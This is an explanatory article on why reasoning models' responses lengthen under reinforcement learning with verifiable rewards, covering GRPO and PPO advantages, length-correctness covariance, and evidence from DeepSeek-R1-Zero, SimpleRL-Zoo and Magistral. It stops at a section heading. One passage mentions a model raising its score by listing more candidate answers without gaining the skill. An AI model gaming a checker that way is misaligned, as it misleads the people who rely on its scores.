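# Why Responses Get Longer When Language Models Are Trained to Reason by Reinforcement Learning

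## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works, and where length enters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming. It produces models called reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes at great length, before answering.

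During this training, responses often get longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer throughout training, although the reward contained no term for length. Researchers disagree about the cause. The cause matters in practice because every extra token takes time and costs money, and developers want to know whether the extra text helps the model reach the answer or is a by-product of the training arithmetic. Each explanation points to a particular step in the training procedure.

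### Tokens, responses and stopping

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a bracket. Given a problem and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The response is everything the model writes for one problem, including both its working and its final answer, and response length is the number of tokens in it. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) writes the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a problem, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy.

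*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally describes generation as continuing until the model produces a special stop token or reaches its token limit, which the developer sets.

A response ends when the model samples a stop token, which has some probability at each position. If that probability were 1 in 500 at every position, responses would average 500 tokens, and lowering it to 1 in 2,000 would raise the average to 2,000. In real models, the stop probability typically stays near zero while the model works through the problem and jumps once it has written a final answer, so much of the length depends on other tokens. Writing "Wait" after a first result leads to another round of checking, while writing "The answer is" means the response will probably end soon. Training can therefore lengthen responses only by shifting next-token probabilities, either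 for the stop token itself or for tokens that affect how soon stopping becomes likely.

### The reward

The checker evaluates only the finished response. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a rule that requires the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and compares it with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the checker compiles the code and runs it against test cases. As a smaller requirement, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its working inside designated tags. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward token by token: every token receives 0 except the stop token, which receives 1 if the text at that point contains a correct answer. The average reward is then the share of attempts that succeed.

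A ten-line solution and a ten-page solution both earn a reward of 1 if they reach the correct answer. Length affects this reward only at the token limit, where a response cut off before it gives an answer usually scores 0.

### The update

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the software samples responses from the current policy, the checker scores them, and the optimizer changes the model's parameters slightly. The basic rule for that change, the policy gradient, fits on one line:

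$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the rule as the product of a gradient and an advantage, $A$. The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response more probable. The advantage measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves it unchanged. The right-hand side splits the response into its tokens, and in this simple form every token has the same $A$. If a correct response contains a mistake and then recovers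 from it, training therefore reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

The last token in the sum affects length differently from the others because it is the stop token, and every earlier token continues the response. When a correct response of 1,000 tokens has a positive advantage, the update favours continuing at 999 positions and stopping at one. These pushes differ in size, so rewarding a long response does not necessarily lengthen the model's output.

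In the simplified model with a constant stop probability $h$, reinforcing a response lowers the stop token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $h$ at each continuation and raises it in proportion to $1-h$ at the stop. If $h$ is 1 in 1,000, a response of average length has 999 continuations, whose decreases add up to 0.999, and one stop, whose increase is also 0.999, so they cancel. In general, the net change for a response of $T$ tokens, counting the stop token, is proportional to $1 - hT$. The average length is $1/h$, so reinforcing a response of that length changes nothing. Reinforcing a longer response makes stopping less likely, and reinforcing a shorter one makes it more likely.

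Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. That average is the gradient of the model's success probability, so the plain update pushes the model toward more correct answers and does not separately favor longer or shorter responses.

### PPO and GRPO

The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and in how far they let the policy move at once. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of samples and uses clipping to prevent destructively large changes. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage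 favours. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a rare token with probability 0.01, which at the usual setting has a ceiling of 0.012 for that round.

For its baseline, PPO usually trains a second network to predict, from each point in a response, how much reward is still to come. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) turns those predictions into an advantage for each token. The second network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that the prediction is also hard, because a long response may revise or contradict its own opening, so the opening does not predict the final score well.

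*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the second network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. A response has a positive advantage if its reward is above that average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

The original run drew 64 responses per problem and limited each to 1,024 tokens, which left them little room to get longer. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run drew 16 responses per problem, with 32 problems per step and an initial limit of 32,768 tokens per response.

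GRPO became the best-known algorithm for this kind of training, but it differs less from other algorithms than its fame suggests. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter survey of the 2025 literature, describes GRPO, PPO and the older REINFORCE method as close relatives and notes that many leading laboratories were not using GRPO at the time. An explanation of longer responses that depends on a detail of GRPO therefore applies only to training runs that share that detail.

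### A group of eight

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. Each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong response has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The update then makes every token of the two correct responses more probable, including the stop token at the end of each. It makes every token of the six wrong responses less probable, with a third of the weight per response. Probability taken from a token goes to the alternatives at that position. Making the stop token less probable at the end of a wrong response therefore makes continuing more probable, while at earlier positions the alternatives that gain probability include stopping. A wrong answer thus pushes toward both longer and shorter responses, and the advantages alone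 do not determine which effect is larger.

GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, or 0.433 in the example, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues dropped the division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves, and *VERPO* (2026) also omits it. The following table gives the advantages with and without the division for a group of eight.

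| Correct out of 8 | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Correct, after scaling | Wrong, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

A correct answer gets a large advantage when the model rarely solves the problem and a small one when it usually does. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this pattern. The penalty for a wrong answer is instead heavy on problems the model usually solves and light on very hard problems, where wrong answers are common.

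Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that a group's update equals the average gradient of the correct responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation (or by its square, if the algorithm skips the division). In the example, the multiplier is 0.433 with the division and 0.1875 without it. The result holds when each response contributes the gradient of its full log-probability, with no adjustment for length. Under that condition, training strengthens whatever the right answers to a problem have in common and the wrong ones lack. Length can be one such feature, but the eight lengths are not used to calculate the advantages.

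### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. If all eight are right, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so dividing by it makes the formula undefined; standard implementations then set the advantages to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. In GRPO, a uniform group therefore gives the model no information about what to do differently. An all-wrong group does not push the model toward longer or shorter answers, however long its eight responses were.

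Such groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ is uniform with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, about 10% when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

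In an extreme case, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about one billion parameters on grade-school word problems. Before training, the model got 0.08% of answers right when given only an instruction. A group of eight answers therefore had a 99.4% chance of being all wrong, which left almost no signal to learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers.

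Developers often discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* does this by sampling extra problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step after a series of other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filter also changes which problems the model learns from as training goes on, because the share of problems the model always solves keeps rising.

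The zero applies only to the reward part of the update. Many GRPO runs also include a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back toward a reference copy of the model, even when a group is uniform. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training on 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and most of the remaining change in the policy came from the KL penalty. PPO with a learned baseline can produce nonzero advantages even in a uniform group. If the second network predicts a reward of 0.1 and all eight attempts fail, their rewards are below the prediction, so their advantages are negative.

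### Four candidate explanations

The plain update depends only on the success rate, so responses should grow either because longer responses help the model succeed or because actual training departs from the plain update. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can hold in the same run. First, if the longer responses to a given problem are right more often than the shorter ones, selecting correct responses also selects long ones. Second, the loss function may itself favour length, since the original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens and so penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Third, when most attempts at a hard problem fail, the way the algorithm distributes the penalty over their tokens may make stopping less probable and lengthen later attempts. Fourth, developers may influence length directly, through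 rewards that depend on the number of tokens or through the token limit.

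## What has been observed, and what would count as an explanation

The debate over these explanations began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text. Other researchers have since repeated this kind of training on many smaller base models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length curve

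The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reported that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while the model's reasoning came to range from hundreds to thousands of tokens. In September, Nature published the revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gave a final accuracy of 77.9%. Both versions plot response length as an average over the training problems at each step.

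DeepSeek drew a causal conclusion from this curve. The January version said that the growth was "not the result of external adjustments", and the Nature version attributes it "only" to "intrinsic adaptation". On this reading, reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason at greater length on harder problems. The team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but kept the causal claim.

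The training details in the Nature version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper partly contradict the claim that the growth in response length came from within the model. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the token limit to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the total count of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose to five to seven times its starting level during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However, the spike came around the time the token limit changed, and longer responses would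 contain more of these words even if their share of the text stayed the same.

The supplement also reports accuracy by difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95%, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. This fits the idea that longer reasoning helps on hard problems, but a model that improved for any other reason would also improve most where it had the most room to improve.

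Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection first appears during reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its reflective responses were not reliably more accurate than its other responses. Training therefore made an existing behavior more frequent, and that behavior alone does not explain the accuracy gain.

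### Ten open base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose in all ten models, and responses got longer in nine. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, for example, grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations, and training raised the model's average benchmark score from 11.3% to 29.2%.

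The team suspected that average length was a superficial measure and added two others. The clip ratio (unrelated to PPO's clipping) is the share of responses that reach the token limit before they end. The average stopped length is the average length of the responses that end normally. In most of the models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the average stopped length rose steadily.

Mistral-7B-v0.1, by contrast, had a high clip ratio and a fluctuating stopped length, and when the team read its responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Its average score still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly because of gains on grade-school word problems. A plot of only its accuracy and average length would have shown the same pattern as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

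Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label four behaviours in the responses: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with verification or backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, these behaviours were common from the start and barely changed, although responses still grew a little. Longer responses can therefore come with new behaviours or with more of the old ones.

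The labels also cast doubt on word counts like DeepSeek's. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training while the labelled behaviours increased. The model often checked a result by recalculating it, without writing that it was checking.

### Magistral's length direction

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, examined how response length depends on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mistral saved copies of a 24-billion-parameter model throughout a run that used only reinforcement learning, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the saved weights varied most. The team moved the final weights by various amounts along these directions to produce a grid of altered models. Each altered model answered the same 512 problems 16 times, and the team calculated its average reward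 and average response length from those 8,192 responses.

Along one direction, reward and length rose together until responses began to meet the length penalty and the token limit. Between averages of 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward without the penalty followed a logarithmic rule:

$$\text{reward} \approx a + b \log(\text{length})$$

Under this rule, reward rises by the same amount each time response length doubles, so an increase from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens goes with the same gain as an increase from 4,000 to 8,000. *Magistral* concludes that the model improves mainly by producing longer responses.

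Because the analysis uses a fixed set of problems, a change in the problems cannot have caused the trend. However, the directions come from the training run, so anything else that changed steadily during the run, such as better algebra or more frequent checking, would also change along them. Moving the weights in the "length" direction therefore alters more than length, and we cannot infer from the logarithmic curve how much reward the extra tokens would bring on their own.

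Mistral also took steps in training its larger model, Magistral Medium, with the stated aim of preventing response length from stagnating. It made the training problems harder as the model improved, and it raised the length allowed without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, but the growth in length was partly an intended result of these changes.

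### What an average length combines

Average response length during training can rise because the problems have changed. Magistral Medium's training problems became harder by design. Discarding groups of responses that are all correct has a similar effect if the developer records length after discarding them. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero imply a training set of about 208,000 problems, most of which appeared only once or twice in training, so each point on its length curve averages over different problems. If DeepSeek shuffled them, the mix stayed roughly constant, but a fixed test set gives a cleaner measure. Results on a fixed set can look quite different. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on 500 fixed MATH problems, compared with 466 for the base model.

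The lengths of right and wrong answers can also change differently during training. *Residual Advantage* (2026) plotted them separately for a model with four billion parameters. Right answers grew longer but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the token limit. These curves come from a single run, and its reward penalized length only in right answers, so it did nothing to limit the length of wrong ones.

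When wrong answers are longer than right ones, a change in accuracy changes the average length. Suppose right answers always take 4,000 tokens. At the start, 40% of answers are right and the wrong ones take 7,000 tokens, for an average of 5,800. Later, 70% are right and the wrong ones take 10,000 tokens. The average is still 5,800, although wrong answers have grown by 3,000 tokens.

Truncated responses can distort the average in the other direction. Suppose the token limit is 8,192 and finished responses average 600 tokens. If 2% of responses reach the limit, the overall average is about 750. If 10% reach it, the average is about 1,360, even though finished responses still average 600. Raising the limit can also increase average length before any further training, because responses that used to stop at the old limit now run on. Some of them reach a correct answer, so accuracy rises too. This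 could account for part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200.

Even finished responses contain text of very different value. A model may check a doubtful step, repeat a correct calculation, or go over the same reasoning several times before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) raises another possibility, that a model may score higher by listing more candidate answers without getting better at the skill being tested. Token counts cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so requires reading the responses, labelling them as Zeng and colleagues did, or removing parts of them to see whether the answer changes.

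### Why two rising curves do not identify a cause

If length and accuracy both rise on a fixed set of problems and the extra text is coherent, longer working may have caused the gain in accuracy. But the model may instead have become more accurate by making better choices at each step, while a feature of the loss function made its responses longer. Both quantities change with the number of training steps, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to the usual interpretation of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In their own GRPO runs, responses kept growing after reward gains had slowed.

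In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, the median response length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training. DeepSeek's account therefore cannot hold for all training of this kind, though it may still be right about DeepSeek's own run.

Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and observing the result. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) varied response length by training three models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, but individual answers scattered more widely around it, which caused the fall. The experiment measures how length affects accuracy, not why ordinary training, without a penalty, makes responses longer. To establish that, researchers have to change a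 suspected cause and measure length.

Such a test needs two runs that share the starting model, the problems, the reward, the token limit, the group size and the number of steps. Several of these affect length by themselves:

- Group size: when Zeng and colleagues sampled only four responses per problem, length shot up without a matching gain in accuracy.
- Format rules: a penalty of −1 for answers in the wrong format made Llama-3.1-8B's responses much longer early in training, again without better accuracy, but in Qwen2.5-7B it eventually shortened them.
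- Partial credit: Mistral found that responses to programming problems grew more slowly when the reward was the fraction of tests passed than when it was all or nothing.

Responses can get shorter or longer depending on the training problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with an algorithm related to GRPO. Responses shrank sharply when the model trained only on a set of visual problems, and grew when the team added a set of harder mathematics problems. The starting model also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer and more accurate responses after training on harder problems, while Mistral-7B-v0.1 wrote longer responses on the hardest set without becoming more accurate.

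A change to the algorithm can also alter two things at once. Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mistral compared three ways of scaling advantages and saw no significant difference in how length grew. This makes removing the division by the standard deviation a less likely cause of any difference in length, though Mistral's setup was not the same. Changing the divisor can also change the size of the gradient, so responses may lengthen more slowly because the model is learning more slowly. Comparing the two runs at equal accuracy, as well as after equal numbers of training steps, helps to detect this.

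### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows what should happen if a single explanation accounted for all of the growth in length. It assumes a run whose responses are growing under a sequence-mean loss, which first averages over the tokens in each response, as the original GRPO does. "Changing the divisor" means switching to a constant-divisor loss, which sums the contributions of all tokens and divides by a fixed number, while keeping everything else the same.

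| Explanation | Change the loss divisor | Make the problems easier | Leave wrong answers out of the update | Raise the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are right more often | Growth continues | Growth weakens if short answers now suffice | Growth continues, because right answers are still longer than average | Growth resumes if the limit was cutting off answers that would have been right |
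| The loss function favours length | Growth slows or stops, mainly in wrong answers | Average growth weakens, because fewer answers are wrong | Growth stops or reverses, because the division favours short right answers | Wrong answers grow toward the new limit, with little gain in accuracy |
| Penalties for failed attempts make stopping less probable | Growth continues, perhaps at a different speed | Growth weakens or reverses, because fewer attempts fail | Growth stops | Growth continues on problems the model still fails |
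| Rewards or token limits act on length directly | Growth continues | A length reward still acts; the limit matters less, because fewer responses reach it | Only the length rules that apply to right answers still act | Length jumps if the old limit was binding; otherwise little changes |

Making the problems easier is a weak test because the first three explanations all predict less growth. The experiments on problem difficulty therefore show that the training problems matter, but not why. Leaving wrong answers out of training is more informative. Growth should continue if longer answers are right more often, and stop if it came from the loss divisor or from penalties for failure. Changing the divisor then helps distinguish between those last two.

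SimpleRL-Zoo and Magistral both used a token-mean loss, which averages over all the tokens in a group at once rather than dividing each response's loss by its length. Responses grew in both, so dividing by length is not necessary for growth. The role of this division in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is uncertain, because the GRPO formula in the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper contains no explicit division by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

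The last explanation predicts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 if the token limit had been cutting answers short. The jump also fits the first explanation, since raising the limit may have let the model finish long answers that turned out to be right. To distinguish between the two, DeepSeek would need to compare long and short answers to the same problems from just before the limit was raised.

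## Selection for longer answers that are right more often

Selection can make responses longer even if nothing in the reward or the loss favours length. The argument has four steps:

1. Before training, the model answers the same problem at different lengths, and some of its answers are long.
2. Among its answers to that problem, the longer ones are right more often.
3. Training makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable.
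4. The average answer therefore gets longer.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that responses grow if longer answers are right more often and shrink if short answers are. This explanation only requires that the model's existing ways of answering differ in how often they succeed, so the model doesn't have to discover that longer reasoning helps.

### The covariance identity

A short derivation gives the speed of the growth. For one problem, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$, $L(y)$ its length and $r(y)$ its reward, with bars for averages over the policy. The advantage is $A(y) = r(y) - \bar r$. Assume that each response's probability grows at a rate proportional to its advantage:

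$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

Here $t$ is training time. A given response always has the same number of tokens, so average length changes only because the probabilities change:

$$\frac{d\bar L}{dt} = \sum_y L(y)\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big) = \overline{L r} - \bar L\,\bar r = \mathrm{Cov}(L, r)$$

Average length therefore changes at a rate equal to the length-correctness covariance. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the covariance is

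$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar L_{\text{right}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Responses get longer when the right answers to a problem are longer on average than the wrong ones, and shorter in the opposite case. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for problems the model solves half the time, and zero for problems it always or never solves. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, replaces $p(1-p)$ with its square root but doesn't change whether responses get longer or shorter.

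Evolutionary biologists know this result as part of the Price equation, published in 1970. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives the biological version, in which natural selection changes the average value of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness if individuals pass the trait on unchanged. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) describes the continuous-time form, which uses growth rates, like the derivation above. In RLVR, responses take the place of individuals, length is the trait and reward is fitness.

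The covariance is taken over answers to the same problem, and pooling different problems can reverse its sign. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, with right answers averaging 320 tokens and wrong ones 280. It solves a hard problem 20% of the time, with right answers averaging 2,200 tokens and wrong ones 1,950. Longer answers are right more often on each problem, so selection lengthens the answers to both. When the two problems are pooled, though, right answers average about 660 tokens and wrong ones about 1,760, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard problem. A researcher who plotted accuracy against length across all problems would wrongly expect selection to shorten responses.

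### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a problem are 1,000 tokens long and are right 80% of the time. The other 90% are 200 tokens long and are right 40% of the time. The average length is 280 tokens and the accuracy is 44%.

The simplest form of training keeps only the right answers and retrains the model on them. Of every 100 answers, 8 are long and right and 36 are short and right, so long answers make up 8 of the 44 kept, or 18%. If the retrained model reproduces that mixture, its average length rises by about 65 tokens, to about 345. Dividing the covariance between length and correctness, 28.8, by the accuracy, 0.44, gives the same increase.

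Each further round doubles the odds of a long answer, because long answers are right twice as often as short ones. In the table, the two success rates are assumed to stay constant.

| Round | Share of long answers | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 280 | 44% |
| 1 | 18% | 345 | 47% |
| 2 | 31% | 446 | 52% |
| 3 | 47% | 576 | 59% |
| 4 | 64% | 712 | 66% |
| 5 | 78% | 824 | 71% |
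| 6 | 88% | 901 | 75% |

Length and accuracy rise together, as they do in the published training curves, although the model gets no better at either kind of answer. Growth speeds up until the two kinds are about equally common, then slows down. Average length cannot pass 1,000 tokens in this example because selection only changes the proportions of answers the model could already write.

### Where real training departs from the identity

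The derivation assumes that training can raise the probability of one response without affecting the others, except that all the probabilities must add up to 1. This assumption does not hold for neural networks, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

Even with a separate adjustable score for each response, ordinary gradient ascent does not quite follow the assumed rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that it changes each score in proportion to the option's advantage multiplied by its current probability, so rare options gain more slowly. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, does follow the rule. If the model in the worked example chose between two options, long and short, ordinary gradient ascent would at first increase the long share at 18% of the rate in the identity.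 If the long share started at 1%, it would at first increase at 2% of that rate. With three or more options, ordinary gradient ascent can even move average length in the direction opposite to the covariance's sign.

The result can still nearly hold when responses share parameters. In the simplified model from earlier, every position has the same stop probability $h$, and a single parameter controls all responses. Reinforcing a response of $T$ tokens changes the stop token's logit in proportion to $1-hT$. Weighting this by the advantage and averaging over responses gives $-h\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, r)$, so the average length, $1/h$, changes at a rate of $(1-h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, r)$. For a model that averages 500 tokens, this is 99.8% of the covariance. The ceiling from the worked example also disappears, because lowering $h$ makes responses of every length above the average more probable, including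 lengths the model almost never wrote before.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, lie somewhere between these extremes. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for policies with separate scores and notes that transformers have a much more complex gradient term. When training makes "Wait" more probable in one right answer, it may also make the word more probable in wrong answers and on other problems.

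*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula on real training runs. The formula predicts changes in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, from the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the covariance correlated only weakly with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is responsible, because the formula assumes plain gradient steps and their runs used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The length identity rests on similar assumptions, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change in length than to its size at a particular step.

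*IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that gives extra advantage to tokens that reduce the model's uncertainty about its final answer. The paper proves that, after one small update, the difference in expected length between this method and GRPO is proportional to a covariance between response length and a measure of how informative each response's tokens are. If long responses contain less information per token, the method should shorten them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 157 tokens before training and 84 after. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.4%.

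### Selection among ways of solving a problem

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for selection by sorting responses into patterns of reasoning, such as adding an extra check at the end of a geometry problem. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the opening of a response that followed the pattern and let it finish. After RLVR, the patterns with high success rates were more common. On the Countdown puzzle, in which the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target, each pattern's success rate barely changed. The model improved mostly by using the better patterns more often, as in the worked example.

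Reinforcement learning can also favor shorter responses when those are right more often, as in Chen and colleagues' long-arithmetic task. They first fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on solutions of 1 to 80 lines, so that it could write at many lengths, and then grouped its responses by number of lines. Responses of one or two lines were the most accurate, and reinforcement learning moved the model strongly toward them.

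Chen and colleagues also worked out the policy that selection leads to if success rates stay constant and the run includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. This optimal policy multiplies each pattern's original probability by $\exp(\text{success rate}/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the worked example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 55 and raise its share from 10% to 86%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which is typical in practice, nearly every answer would be long.

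Reaching that point can take a long time. In their mathematical model, training is fast if the starting accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one. If the second-best pattern's success rate is also above the starting accuracy, that pattern becomes more common too, which slows the spread of the best one. Their upper bound on this delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. A long method could therefore be the most accurate and still not spread within a practical training run.

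### Parity with rare worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a task that let them control each step of the selection argument. The model is given 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and must find their product, known as the parity. Short demonstrations contain only the answer, while long ones contain the running product after each number, which takes 50 tokens and ends with the answer. The team trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in a mixture of 25% long and 75% short demonstrations.

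The long form is easy to learn because each new token is the previous one multiplied by the next number. The short form is very hard to learn because changing any one of the 50 numbers reverses the answer, so a model that uses only 49 of them does no better than guessing. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity in one step, even though a small transformer has enough capacity to compute it.

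After this first stage, samples from the model reflected the training data. 25% were long and nearly always right, and the other 75% were short guesses that were right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the model gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after more than ten million training sequences.

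Reinforcement learning changed this almost immediately. Greedy accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), one of the three algorithms the team used. STaR samples answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains the model to predict the tokens of the rest. If a share $p$ of the answers is long and always right, and the others are right half the time, the share of long answers among the right ones is

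$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a long answer, $p/(1-p)$, double in each round. The retrained model gives long answers as often as they appear in its new training data, so $p'$ becomes the starting share for the next round. From 25%, the share rises to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds.

#### Why greedy decoding changes at one-third

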